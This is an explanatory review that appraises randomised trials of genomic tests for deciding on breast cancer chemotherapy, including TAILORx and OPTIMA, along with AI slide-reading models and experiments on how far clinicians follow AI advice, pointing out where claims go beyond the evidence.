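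The investigators had decided beforehand that a fall in five-year disease-free survival from 90% to 87% without chemotherapy would be unacceptable. Such a fall would mean a 32% higher rate of events. They observed an 8% higher rate, and the data were compatible with anything from 6% lower to 24% higher.

Some features of the trial could have hidden a small benefit. Only 199 of the 836 events were distant recurrences, the kind that chemotherapy does most to prevent, and well over half were new cancers or deaths without a recurrence. Also, 18% of the women assigned to chemotherapy did not receive it. The investigators enlarged the trial to allow for this and also compared women by the treatment they actually received, which gave nine-year rates of 83.1% and 84.7%. The results rule out a large average gain from chemotherapy, but not a gain of about one percentage point.

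Among women with scores from 11 to 25, those with higher scores had more distant recurrences, but Sparano and colleagues found no sign that chemotherapy helped them more. The score was therefore prognostic but not detectably predictive, at least when they analysed women of all ages together. The results looked different among women aged 50 or under.

| Recurrence score, women aged 50 or under | Free of distant recurrence at nine years, hormone therapy alone | With chemotherapy | Women treated to avoid one distant recurrence |
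|---|---|---|---|
| 11–15 | 97.2% | 98.0% | 125 |
| 16–20 | 93.6% | 95.2% | 63 |
| 21–25 | 86.9% | 93.4% | 15 |

These figures come from exploratory analyses of small groups. Based on the published standard errors, the 6.5-point difference at scores of 21 to 25 could be anything from about one point in favour of hormone therapy alone to 14 points in favour of chemotherapy. Overall survival at nine years was similar with and without chemotherapy. But the difference in disease-free survival persisted. At 12 years, according to ECOG-ACRIN's *HealthDay News Informs the Public of the 12-Year TAILORx Results*, chemotherapy had raised disease-free survival from 77.2% to 84.8% in younger women with scores of 16 to 20, and from 75.0% to 82.4% in those with scores of 21 to 25.

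Another randomised trial, RxPONDER, supports the finding. It tested chemotherapy in women with one to three affected lymph nodes and a score of 25 or less. According to *Clinical outcomes in estrogen receptor-positive early-stage breast cancer patients*, chemotherapy improved disease-free survival in premenopausal but not postmenopausal women.

A recurrence score of 22 may justify leaving out chemotherapy for a woman of 65 but not for a woman of 45. An oncologist who knew only the main result of TAILORx would give both women the same advice.

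Chemotherapy may have helped the younger women partly by causing early menopause, which deprives these tumours of oestrogen. Sparano and colleagues raised this possibility but had not recorded which women stopped menstruating. Only 13% of the premenopausal women had treatment to suppress their ovaries. If the explanation is right, ovarian suppression might give a younger woman much of the same benefit without chemotherapy.

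TAILORx did not randomise women with scores of 10 or less, or of 26 or more. About 3% of the low-scoring women had a distant recurrence within nine years, so even a drug that prevented every recurrence would have lowered their risk by only about three percentage points. For them, a prognostic result is nearly enough to decide against chemotherapy. About 13% of the high-scoring women had a distant recurrence despite chemotherapy, but the trial cannot show how many would have had one without it. The evidence for giving these women chemotherapy comes from stored samples like those from NSABP B-20. An oncologist therefore has better evidence for omitting chemotherapy at a middling score than for giving it at a high one.

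The US National Cancer Institute sponsored TAILORx. Genomic Health, which ran the test, paid for the collection of follow-up information and recommended some changes to the manuscript, but the trial's own statisticians and doctors did the analysis.

### OPTIMA

News reports in 2026, including Down To Earth's and Medical Brief's *DNA test helps breast cancer patients avoid chemo* (2026), gave the result of the OPTIMA trial as a five-year survival rate of 93.7% without chemotherapy and 94.9% with it. The conference abstract, which Medical Brief reprinted, gives the measure as invasive breast cancer-free survival. This measure counts a woman whose cancer has returned as a treatment failure even if she is still alive, whereas a survival rate would count her as a survivor.

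The investigators randomised 4,429 patients in six countries, all of whom would normally have had chemotherapy. They were aged 40 or over and had hormone-sensitive, HER2-negative cancer with up to nine affected lymph nodes. If no nodes were affected, the tumour had to be larger than three centimetres. The control group was assigned chemotherapy followed by hormone therapy. In the test-directed group, only patients with a Prosigna score above 60 had chemotherapy. The investigators withheld the scores, and patients who had chemotherapy did not know which group they were in. This made it harder for a reassuring or worrying score to influence the rest of their care.

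The ASCO Post's *Phase III OPTIMA Trial* (2026) reports slightly different figures, which the chief investigator, Robert Stein, presented at the meeting. Both sets of figures cover patients treated as the trial's protocol required.

| Patients | Control group | Test-directed group | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, in the abstract | 91.5% | 90.4% | 3 points |
| All, as presented | 91.8% | 90.3% | 3 points |
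| Low score, in the abstract | 94.9% | 93.7% | 3.5 points |
| Low score, as presented | 94.8% | 93.6% | 3.5 points |

The figures in the news reports thus apply only to patients with a low score, about two thirds of the total. They are also more useful to a patient with such a score, because high-scoring patients had the same treatment in both groups and their results have little bearing on her choice. The presented gap is wider among all patients (1.5 points) than among low scorers (1.2 points), although treatment differed between the groups only for low scorers. The excess must come from chance or from the exclusion of patients who departed from the protocol, either of which can easily shift figures this small.

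OPTIMA was a non-inferiority trial, so the investigators set out to show that leaving out chemotherapy would worsen patients' outcomes by no more than a limit fixed in advance. They chose a limit of three percentage points after consulting patients and clinicians, according to the University of Glasgow's *Gene test can safely spare many breast cancer patients of chemotherapy* (2026). That is one extra recurrence or death for every 33 patients, and it equals the whole gain that the badly calibrated model showed in the worked example. Someone who fears recurrence more than side effects might well have chosen a lower limit.

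The result was better than the limit required. Stein concluded that chemotherapy will prevent at most two recurrences for every 100 low-scoring patients who have it. The best single estimate is 1.2, which means treating about 83 patients for one to benefit. UBC News, from the university where one of the test's inventors works, wrote that chemotherapy has "no net benefit" for these patients. That claim is stronger than the trial supports, because the data are compatible with both no benefit and a benefit of two percentage points, and whether two points outweigh the side effects is for the patient to judge.

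CancerNetwork's *Prosigna-Guided Adjuvant Therapy Shows Noninferiority in ER+/HER2– Breast Cancer* (2026) describes the trial's design correctly, but a misprint attributes the low-score results to patients with a score "of at least 60". A reader who saw only that paragraph could think the trial had shown chemotherapy to be unnecessary for the patients at highest risk.

CancerNetwork also reports that the investigators acknowledged limited follow-up, with a median of four years and 63% of patients in the trial for less than five. Hormone-sensitive cancers often return late. In the 12-year results of TAILORx, recurrences after the first five years outnumbered the earlier ones. Stein replied that most of chemotherapy's effect on recurrence appears within five years. In The ASCO Post's *Joseph Sparano on Long-Term Breast Cancer Recurrence and Survival Data From TAILORx*, the lead investigator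 of TAILORx likewise reported that chemotherapy did not prevent the late recurrences. If both are right, longer follow-up will show more relapses among OPTIMA patients without much changing the gap between the groups. The 93.6% figure still doesn't represent a patient's chance of being free of cancer for good.

The results for subgroups are much less certain than the overall result. Among low-scoring patients with four to nine affected nodes, 91.5% of the test-directed group were alive and free of breast cancer at five years, compared with 93.1% of the control group. Without chemotherapy, the rate of breast cancer events or death could plausibly be from 38% lower to 129% higher than with it. At the upper end, about 85% would be alive and free of breast cancer, eight points fewer than in the control group. Stein presented the safety of omitting chemotherapy in these patients as a new finding.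 He argued that the effect of chemotherapy did not appear to vary with the number of nodes, so the result for the whole low-score group should hold for them. This inference is reasonable, but there is much less direct evidence for a patient with seven affected nodes than for one with two.

Premenopausal women in OPTIMA did about as well without chemotherapy (94.2%) as with it (95.5%). *The Use of Genomic Assays to Guide Chemotherapy in Breast Cancer* notes that, unlike in the earlier trials, premenopausal women in OPTIMA had to have at least three years of ovarian suppression. This fits the idea that chemotherapy had helped younger women in TAILORx by shutting down their ovaries, but does not prove it, because the investigators did not randomise suppression and the two trials used different tests on different patients. For now, a 45-year-old who declines chemotherapy because of OPTIMA needs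 the ovarian suppression that the trial's patients had.

Jame Abraham, a breast cancer specialist at the Cleveland Clinic, told The ASCO Post that nobody has worked out how Prosigna scores correspond to the Oncotype DX scores that American oncologists know better. He noted that four trials covering 18,000 patients and three different tests had given remarkably consistent results. That consistency supports genomic scores in general but does not provide a cut-off that carries over from one test to another.

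### Patients whom the trials barely included

OPTIMA excluded women under 40. About 90% of its patients were White, and fewer than 1% were men. The low-score result may well apply to other patients, but the trial included too few of them to test this.

Researchers have more data on race for Oncotype DX, and the findings conflict. *Prognostic consistency of oncotype DX® molecular assay across racial groups* (Abou Zeidane, Hauk and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 1,122 women at one cancer centre in Cleveland, of whom 142 were African American and 967 White. After five years, 90.7% of the African American women and 90.4% of the White women were alive without a recurrence. Abou Zeidane and colleagues concluded that the score is universally applicable, but their figures do not support so broad a claim. After adjustment for score and clinical factors, the rate of recurrence or death among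 African American women could have been anywhere from 28% lower to 119% higher than among White women. In the middle range of scores, as older cut-offs defined it, 80.5% of African American women were free of recurrence at five years, compared with 88.1% of White women. The records also lacked structured information about who had chemotherapy or hormone therapy, so the comparison cannot separate the performance of the test from differences in treatment.

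TAILORx avoids some of these problems because its investigators followed a common treatment plan. According to Sparano's presentation, Black women in the trial had a higher risk of recurrence in the first five years, and neither social circumstances nor adherence to treatment explained the difference. If women in one group relapse more often than other women with the same score, a risk estimate that ignores this will be too low for them. Their estimated gain from chemotherapy will also be too low, as it was with the model that halved every risk.

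*Racial differences in predictive value of the 21-gene recurrence score assay* examined whether chemotherapy works equally well across racial groups at a given score. It used a US cancer registry to compare women with scores above 25 who had chemotherapy with those who did not.

| Group | Women with scores above 25 | Breast cancer deaths with chemotherapy, relative to none | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
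| White | 10,697 | 27% lower | 41% lower to 8% lower |
| Black | 1,282 | 25% lower | 57% lower to 31% higher |
| Asian American and Pacific Islander | 1,144 | 34% higher | 44% lower to 223% higher |

Only the result for White women was statistically significant, and the study cites this as a sign that the score predicts benefit less well in other women. But the estimates for Black and White women are almost the same, and the range is wider for Black women because the study included fewer of them. Doctors and patients also decided who had chemotherapy, so treatment was not randomized. These results give a Black woman with a high score no good reason to doubt that chemotherapy would help her. For Asian American women, the registry provides almost no evidence either way.

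### Slide-reading models tested on stored trial samples

Trials like OPTIMA take more than a decade from planning to results, and the developers of a new model seldom wait that long. A quicker method is to apply the model to tissue preserved from an earlier randomised trial. The patients' outcomes are already known, so researchers can group them by the new score and compare, within each group, those who had chemotherapy with those who did not. If chemotherapy helped patients with high scores but not those with low scores, the model may be predictive.

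Researchers at the Technion, an Israeli university, used this method on samples from TAILORx. The Israeli news outlet Arutz Sheva reported that they published the work in *The Lancet Oncology*. Their model takes minutes to turn a slide image into a score that estimates both the risk of recurrence and the likely benefit of chemotherapy. The team trained it on more than 170,000 samples, then tested it on thousands of other patients from hospitals in Australia, the United States and Israel.

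Gil Shamai, a project leader, said that the team could not state simple rules for how the model they had built calculates a score. He relied instead on the accuracy of its predictions and their consistency across hospitals, in line with the view that reliability is enough without an explanation.

The checks at other hospitals and the work on TAILORx samples support different claims. Consistent results across hospitals are evidence that the model's prognostic results hold when the scanner, laboratory and population change. They are poor evidence that the model predicts the benefit of chemotherapy, because doctors at those hospitals chose who received it. The most important evidence for that claim comes from the women in TAILORx who were randomly assigned to have chemotherapy or not, all of whom had Oncotype DX scores between 11 and 25. Claims about women with higher or lower scores would need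 other evidence.

Chemotherapy also brought little benefit to the randomised women overall, raising the share free of distant recurrence at nine years by half a percentage point. If the model picked out a fifth of these women and the other four fifths gained nothing, the chosen fifth would have gained 2.5 points on average, or one woman in 40. The gain could be larger only if chemotherapy had made recurrence more likely in some of the others, or if the half-point estimate is too low. To judge how much the model adds, an oncologist would need to know the gain in each group, with its margin of error, and whether the researchers had fixed the model and its cut-off before looking at the outcomes, because with enough cut-offs to choose from, some division of the patients will look predictive by chance.

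No patient in such a study has been treated differently because of the model's score. The Technion team was preparing a clinical trial in Brazil and India, where few women can get genomic tests. Those patients could gain the most from a cheap test, but they differ most from the women whose samples and records the team has used so far. Until the new trial has results, an oncologist in São Paulo has less reason to rely on the score than one in Haifa.

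The developers of ArteraAI's prostate cancer model also used stored slides, from a trial that randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without hormone therapy, so they could test whether the model predicts the benefit of hormone therapy. The result does not apply to chemotherapy for breast cancer or to ArteraAI Breast, which is prognostic because it classifies women by their risk of distant spread.

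### Agreement with an existing test

Agendia took another shortcut with the slide-reading model it is training to estimate MammaPrint results, comparing the model's scores with those of MammaPrint itself. In a release described by LA Times, the company said it had trained the model on 70,000 slide images and tested it on 372 patients from the RASTER study. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.954, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Agendia had not published the figures in a peer-reviewed paper.

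A patient whose slide the model rates as low risk needs to know how often the tissue test would have rated a tumour like hers as high risk. A correlation, like the AUC, does not give her that number. If the model shifted every MammaPrint score by the same amount towards the low-risk end, the correlation would still be 1, but some high-risk patients would cross the cut-off and might go without chemotherapy. The correlation also does not show whether the mismatches cluster near the cut-off, where even a small one can change the treatment.

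Agendia also reported that after ten years, 98.1% of the patients the model rated low risk had not died of breast cancer, compared with 86.7% of those it rated high risk. This gap suggests that the model is prognostic. But the release does not compare similar patients with and without chemotherapy, so it does not show how much the drugs would have changed either figure.

If later work showed that the model and the tissue test almost always put patients on the same side of the cut-off, the evidence for MammaPrint could also be used to support the model. That evidence includes the MINDACT trial. According to Sparano and colleagues, 644 patients in the trial with high clinical risk but a low MammaPrint result did not receive chemotherapy. More than 92% of them were alive and free of distant spread after five years. MammaPrint's weaknesses would then apply to the model too. For now, even Agendia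 does not rate the model as highly as the tissue test.

The company that makes MammaPrint runs a registry of 25,000 patients, including nearly 3,000 women who describe themselves as Black and more than 2,000 who describe themselves as Latina. Most trials have enrolled far fewer Black and Latina women. The registry can help show whether MammaPrint's risk groups are accurate for these women. It provides much weaker evidence on how much chemotherapy helps them, because doctors choose their treatment.

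### Models tested on past patients

PhenopyCell is a model for small-cell lung cancer, a fast-growing disease in which most patients whose cancer has spread survive for 12 to 13 months. Its developers applied it to the diagnostic slides of 281 patients at three American hospitals and compared its predictions with how the patients had responded to platinum-based chemotherapy. According to *AI Tool Predicts Whether Small Cell Lung Cancer Will Respond to Treatment*, a press release about the 2026 study republished by Technology Networks, the model was more accurate than manual analysis. Patients who did well had more immune cells around their clusters of tumour cells, arranged in a more orderly pattern.

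The release says that patients can therefore avoid treatments that are unlikely to help them. The study cannot support this, because it had no comparison group without chemotherapy. Patients with a strong immune reaction to their tumours might live longer whatever treatment they have. If so, the model predicts survival rather than benefit from chemotherapy, and patients with low scores might gain as much from chemotherapy as those with high scores. Tumour shrinkage is better evidence of benefit than survival, because these tumours rarely shrink without treatment. But chemotherapy may also give a patient some extra weeks by slowing a tumour's growth without shrinking it. Standard treatment now also includes immunotherapy. If some of the 281 patients had it, the pattern of immune cells may have indicated who would respond to immunotherapy rather than to chemotherapy.

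The three hospitals that supplied the patients also helped develop the model, so its performance elsewhere is unknown. The number of patients is also small. If, for example, 30 of them belonged to an ethnic minority and the model was right about 24, its true accuracy in that group could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

The finding could justify enrolling patients in a trial that randomises treatment according to the score, but withholding platinum chemotherapy because of a low score would be a mistake. Trial results suggest that a woman with early breast cancer and a low genomic score loses a percentage point or two of benefit by forgoing chemotherapy. Small-cell lung cancer is likely to kill within about a year, and nobody has measured how much patients with low scores would lose by going without platinum, the standard treatment.

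## Experiments with clinicians: recommendations and accuracy information

In a trial such as TAILORx, doctors follow a plan that links each score to a treatment. In a clinic they can disregard a score, and other evidence may conflict with it. For example, one drug may have worked better on average in a trial, while a model recommends another for a particular patient. Researchers have tested doctors in this situation, mostly with invented or past patients, to see which source they follow and whether information about the model's accuracy changes their choice.

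### A model that contradicts a trial

Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, gave 32 physicians 12 versions of one case, a 62-year-old man newly diagnosed with multiple myeloma. The physicians chose between two unnamed treatments, "red" and "blue". The researchers invented the trial and the model as well as the patients, so that nobody could recognise a real drug or product. For each patient, the physicians chose a treatment three times as they received more information:

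1. The trial result showed how long people on each treatment lived without their cancer worsening, and how often they had side effects. A notice stated whether this patient would have qualified for the trial.
2. The model's predictions covered the same outcomes for this patient alone.
3. An accuracy disclosure stated whether the model's training data included similar patients, and how well the model performed on patients from several other institutions.

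Each time, the physicians rated their confidence in their choice from 1 to 10. After seeing the predictions, they also rated the model's reliability.

The trial always favoured red, which gave longer survival with similar side effects. Four facts about the patient varied. If he was frail and needed a lot of help at home, he would not have qualified for the trial. If he had kidney disease, the model's training data included no patients like him. High-risk genetic changes in the tumour led the model to predict no survival gain from red. Chronic lung disease led it to predict more side effects from one of the treatments.

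To produce the survival predictions, the researchers multiplied the trial's survival curve by a factor that depended on the patient:

predicted survival at time *t* = trial survival at time *t* × exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …).

Each *x* is a patient characteristic, and each β is a weight that the researchers chose with a myeloma specialist. The formula moves the trial's curve up or down. No choice in the experiment was right or wrong, because the formula wasn't based on any real patient's outcome.

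The table shows how many of the 32 physicians chose blue at each stage.

| Patient | Model's prediction | Chose blue: trial only | Prediction added | Disclosure added | Model's reliability, before and after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Same as trial | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7.3, 7.4 |
| Fit | Red better, but more side effects | 2 | 9 | 8 | 5.9, 6.7 |
| Fit | No survival gain from red | 0 | 21 | 22 | 5.9, 6.6 |
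| Fit | No survival gain from red, more side effects | 0 | 28 | 29 | 6.0, 6.6 |
| Frail | Same as trial | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6.0, 6.8 |
| Frail | Red better, but more side effects | 7 | 17 | 18 | 5.8, 6.5 |
| Frail | No survival gain from red | 7 | 25 | 27 | 5.7, 6.5 |
| Frail | No survival gain from red, more side effects | 6 | 29 | 31 | 5.9, 7.0 |
| Frail, kidney disease | Same as trial | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6.0, 4.4 |
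| Frail, kidney disease | Red better, more side effects from blue | 11 | 4 | 10 | 6.0, 4.5 |
| Frail, kidney disease | No survival gain from red | 7 | 30 | 29 | 5.6, 4.8 |
| Frail, kidney disease | No survival gain from red, more side effects from blue | 11 | 5 | 14 | 5.5, 3.9 |

When the model predicted no survival gain from red and no extra side effects from blue, most physicians who had chosen red switched away from it. Of the 32 who had chosen red for each of the two fit patients, 21 switched for one and 28 for the other. For the frail patients without kidney disease, 18 of 25 and 23 of 26 switched, and for the frail patient with kidney disease, 23 of 25 did. These physicians switched before receiving any information about how the model was trained or tested. Fewer physicians switched when the model disagreed with the trial only about side effects.

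Some clinicians switched with misgivings. For the fit patient, for whom red offered no survival gain and side effects were similar, mean confidence fell from 7.2 to 6.3 when the prediction appeared and recovered only to 6.8 after the disclosure. When the model's prediction for a frail patient matched the trial, confidence rose from 6.0 to 6.5 with the prediction and to 7.2 after the disclosure.

Hussain and colleagues describe the switching as consistent with automation bias. The physicians did defer to the model without checking it, but nothing in the experiment made the model wrong, so their switching does not count as over-reliance. Deferring is hard to defend for a fit patient, because a randomised trial covered people like him and the model's quality was unknown, although only the model took his high-risk genetics into account. The case for the model is stronger for a frail patient,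 because the trial had excluded people like him.

The design may also have encouraged switching. The screen labelled the trial data "Population Level" and the predictions "Patient Level", which could make the predictions seem more relevant. Physicians had to pick red or blue and could not ask a colleague or order another test. Of 284 physicians invited, 32 took part, in early 2023. All were aged 40 or under, and 29 were still in training. On average, they rated their comfort with machine learning at 2.2 out of 5. Older specialists, or doctors who have since used AI at work, might behave differently.

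### Whether the disclosure changed their choice

Reassuring disclosures raised the model's reliability rating for all eight patients but never changed the number of physicians choosing blue by more than two. This is unsurprising, since reassurance gives physicians little reason to stop following a model. The four patients with kidney disease are a better test, because the physicians learned that the model had not been trained on anyone like them. Reliability ratings fell for all four, by 0.8 to 1.6 points.

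The disclosure changed treatment choices in one case but barely in another. When the model predicted more side effects from blue, some physicians switched to red, and about as many switched back after the disclosure. When it predicted similar side effects and no survival gain from red, 30 physicians chose blue before the disclosure and 29 after it. About seven had chosen blue when they saw only the trial, so about seven would have chosen it after the disclosure if they had discarded the prediction.

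Another frail man differed from this patient only in having no kidney disease. Seven physicians initially chose blue for each man. The physicians then learned that the model had been trained on people like one of the men but not people like the other. They trusted the model less for the man unlike those in its training data, rating its reliability at 4.8, compared with 6.5 for the other man. But they relied on it just as much, with 29 choosing blue for him and 27 for the other man.

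One possible reason is that physicians put survival first, as many said in their written answers, and so may find a prediction about survival harder to dismiss than one about side effects. Another is that rejecting the model left them with no good alternative, since the frail man would not have qualified for the trial either. The researchers left out patients whom the trial covered but the model did not, partly to shorten the study, so they could not test whether doctors who are warned about a model go back to sound evidence when they have it.

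The disclosure also gave physicians a mixed message, because alongside the warning they read that the survival models had a concordance index of 0.91 on patients from other institutions. This index, like the AUC, measures discrimination. One physician took the missing training data as "a disclaimer and not a big deal since it had good performance". But the figure could not support the prediction even for a patient well represented in the data. The disclosure described separate survival models for red and blue. If the red model underestimated everyone's survival by the same proportion, red's predicted advantage could disappear while both indices stayed at 0.91. To judge the prediction, a physician needed to know how well calibrated the predicted risks were and how well the models estimated the difference between the treatments.

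Six physicians worked through this case again while explaining their thinking to a researcher. All six chose blue after seeing the prediction, but four went back to red after the disclosure. In the main experiment, only three of the 32 had changed their choice at that point. Hussain and colleagues suspect that being observed affected the six physicians. Giving reasons aloud may also have made them take the warning more seriously, though six volunteers are too few to show it.

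For three patients, the researchers also told the physicians that they had tested whether the model could reproduce the trial's result from the records of similar patients, and whether it had succeeded. For the frail patient about whom the model and the trial agreed, the reliability rating rose from 6.8 to 7.3 after a successful replication and fell to 5.1 after a failed one. The number of physicians choosing red stayed at 27 after the success and fell to 26 after the failure.

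Afterwards, 20 of the 32 could not correctly describe the replication test. A doctor who does not know how a test works may not realize that it does not apply to her patient. This replication used people who would have qualified for the trial, and the frail man would not have. The physicians could learn little about him from it, yet their ratings of the model changed with the result.

Hussain and colleagues suggest that systems might require doctors to review a model's quality before seeing its prediction. Their experiment did not test whether this would help, because doctors always saw the prediction first. It also had no comparison group that made a third choice without new information, and some doctors might have changed their minds even without it.

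*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial that used a more recent system, ChatGPT-5.1. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases alongside the system's recommendations. According to the registry summary on DecenTrialz, the intervention combines information about baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The two could have quite different effects, since only the signal for each case could help a doctor tell the system's good advice from its bad. Because the trial tests them together, it cannot show how much either contributes.

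### Changing a radiotherapy dose

Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, studied how doctors decide how much radiation to give in the remaining sessions of a course of treatment, a choice with many possible answers. Their software, ARCliDS, compares scans and other measurements from before and during treatment, then recommends a dose for each session. Nine doctors assessed eight past patients with lung cancer, and eight doctors assessed nine with liver cancer, for 72 decisions per disease. For each patient, the doctor entered a dose, saw the recommendation, and entered a dose again.

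Doctors changed 41 of the lung doses (57%) and 34 of the liver doses (47%), usually in the direction the software recommended. They tended to make larger changes when their first dose was further from the recommendation. They also rated their trust in each recommendation, and those ratings correlated with how close their final dose was to the recommended one (0.59 for lung cancer and 0.70 for liver cancer).

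The correlation does not show that trust caused the agreement. A doctor whose first dose already matched the recommendation would count as agreeing, and would probably think well of software that confirmed her judgement. Two of the lung doctors changed none of their doses. One still gave every recommendation the highest trust rating. The other wrote that several trials had shown no benefit from raising the dose, which would be a reason to distrust the advice even if it had come from a person. That doctor did change two liver doses.

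Doctors agreed more on doses after seeing the software's advice. Niraula and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when doctors give each patient identical doses and close to 0 when doses vary as much for the same patient as between patients. For individual doctors, it rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver cancer. Agreement was still poor, and the margins of error were wide enough that chance could explain the increase. Greater agreement also doesn't show that the doses were right, since doctors who all follow the same bad advice will agree more too.

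Were the new doses better? Nobody knew what would have happened to these patients at other doses, so Niraula and colleagues used the software's own estimates. They scored each dose as

chance of controlling the tumour × (1 − chance of harming healthy tissue).

A dose with an 80% chance of control and a 10% chance of harm scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Among the lung doses that doctors changed, the mean score rose by 0.001, but the median fell by 0.001, so at least half of the changes lowered the score or left it unchanged. For liver cancer, the mean rose by 0.006 and the median by 0.003. Niraula and colleagues see an overall improvement, but the gains are tiny even if the software's estimates are correct. If the estimates are wrong, a doctor could raise the score by choosing a worse dose.

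The liver estimates warrant particular caution because treatment had controlled the tumour in 95 of the 99 patients in the data. The software therefore had few failures to learn from, and it predicted good control at almost any dose. About three quarters of the changes to liver doses were reductions. A reduction might spare the liver, but the data gave little evidence about when it would let the tumour grow.

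All the doctors also saw graphs of the software's uncertainty and of where the patient stood among others in the data, so the study cannot show what difference this kind of accuracy information made. Niraula and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance, but they could not measure it because the right answers were not known.

### When the algorithm is known to be wrong

In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) compared physicians' corrections with a known right answer. Before each radiotherapy session for bladder cancer, software can redraw the outline of the target to match the day's scan, and a physician then corrects it. The researchers chose 13 small areas where two algorithms disagreed by more than five millimetres and where nearby landmarks, such as the edge of a bone, showed the true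 position. Thirteen physicians corrected outlines from both algorithms without knowing which had drawn them.

The starting outline affected the final one because the physicians only partly corrected the errors. In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the algorithm whose outline began further from the true position also ended further from it. The physicians did notice that something was wrong, since they made the larger correction to the worse outline in 119 of the comparisons, but they corrected too little. On average, about 70% of the error remained, so an outline that began ten millimetres out would end about seven millimetres out. The best corrector left 43% of the error, and another removed essentially none. Physicians with at least two years' experience drawing these outlines left less error than those with under two, but only by 12 or 13 percentage points.

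The remaining errors can affect treatment. Radiotherapists add a safety margin around the target to allow for movement and mistakes. With a three-millimetre margin, five of the 13 areas would have received too little radiation under the algorithm that was usually worse. After the physicians' combined corrections, three areas would still have received too little. A seven-millimetre margin cut this to one, but a wider margin exposes more healthy tissue.

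These were difficult areas, chosen because the algorithms disagreed there, and they typically made up just over 1% of the target. Over the rest of the outline, the two algorithms typically differed by less than two millimetres. The study also had no group that drew outlines from scratch, so it does not show that doctors would do better without the software. It does show that a doctor's review cannot be counted on to remove an algorithm's errors. It also recorded partial reliance, which a simple choice between accepting and rejecting advice would have missed.

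Doctors who become less accurate after bad AI advice may not be especially easily misled by machines, since the same bad advice from a person might mislead them just as much. The design of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, for example, leaves both explanations open, because it compares physicians who receive erroneous advice from a language model with others whose AI advice is free of errors. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers also need to give doctors the same wrong advice and attribute it to a person.

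In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with written advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers labelled it as coming from an AI system for some participants and from an experienced radiologist for others.

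Accurate advice led to much better diagnoses than inaccurate advice, whether or not it was labeled as coming from AI. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but the label made no detectable difference to their diagnoses. A study that asked only for their opinions would therefore have found an algorithm aversion that did not show up in their diagnoses.

About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong. These shares probably overstate how many were misled, because with only two such cases, some participants might have misread both X-rays without any advice. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of right advice.

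Gaube and colleagues' result supports the objection, at least for X-rays in 2021, but errors from AI can still do harm. A faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas a colleague's mistake usually affects only that colleague's patients. A doctor can also ask a colleague how sure they are and why.

### Instructions and findings

The wording of advice can change how closely doctors follow it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues asked 438 clinicians to read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line and decide whether to send medical help or the police. They told the clinicians to call the police only if the man in crisis might turn violent. The researchers varied his race and religion at random and gave some clinicians advice from a model they had deliberately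 biased towards recommending police for African-American and Muslim men.

Some clinicians received instructions from the model, such as to call the police. Others received findings, such as a flag that the call involved a risk of violence. Clinicians without AI advice showed no detectable bias. Those given biased instructions had 54% higher odds of calling the police for an African-American man than for a white man. For example, if they called the police for 30% of white men, they would call for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. Among clinicians given biased findings, the difference in odds was 12% and could easily have been due to chance.

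Wording advice as a finding seems an easy way to protect against a bad model, but it may also reduce the influence of a good one. With an unbiased model, an instruction to call the police multiplied the odds that a clinician would do so by 2.7, compared with 1.6 for a flag. If the model had been right more often than the clinicians, the softer wording could have led to fewer correct decisions. The experiment did not establish which calls needed the police, so it measured bias but not whether clinicians relied on the model appropriately.

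The myeloma experiment also shows that this protection has limits. Hussain and colleagues, citing Adam and colleagues' result, presented predicted outcomes instead of recommendations, but most physicians still followed the model on survival. When there are only two treatments, a survival curve that removes the advantage of one comes close to recommending the other. Showing outcomes leaves room for what the patient values, but it does not ensure that the doctor questions the figures.

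### Better answers with GPT-4

The strongest evidence that AI can improve doctors' treatment decisions comes from a randomised experiment outside cancer care. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), researchers recruited 92 physicians between November 2023 and April 2024 and gave them five written cases based on real patients. All the physicians could use their usual sources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and half could also use GPT-4, then a leading language model. They received information about each case in stages and answered open questions about tests and treatment. Graders marked their responses against lists of good answers that experts had agreed on.

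Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and those without it scored 35.7%. The gain was 6.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences between cases and physicians, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 10.2. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Longer answers tended to score higher, and the gain shrank to 3.7 points when the researchers adjusted for length.

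Doctors could score higher by listing more ideas, because correct points earned credit and wrong ones were not penalised. A doctor who copied ten suggestions from GPT-4, six good and four bad, would have scored the same as one who picked out the six good ones. In treatment, the four bad suggestions could matter more than the six good ones. The researchers therefore assessed potential harm separately and found little difference. Raters judged 4.2% of answers highly likely to cause harm in the GPT-4 group and 2.9% in the other group. The share that could cause severe harm was nearly the same, at 7.7% and 7.5%.

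GPT-4 on its own scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it. They may have added little to its answers, like the doctor in the hundred cases who always follows the algorithm. But the researchers ran GPT-4 alone only 25 times, and the physicians could have been several points better or worse than it. The study also did not track which suggestions physicians accepted, so it shows that access to GPT-4 improved their written answers but not whether they relied on it appropriately. Newer models may score higher, which would make following them more valuable but would not show that doctors had become better at catching their mistakes.

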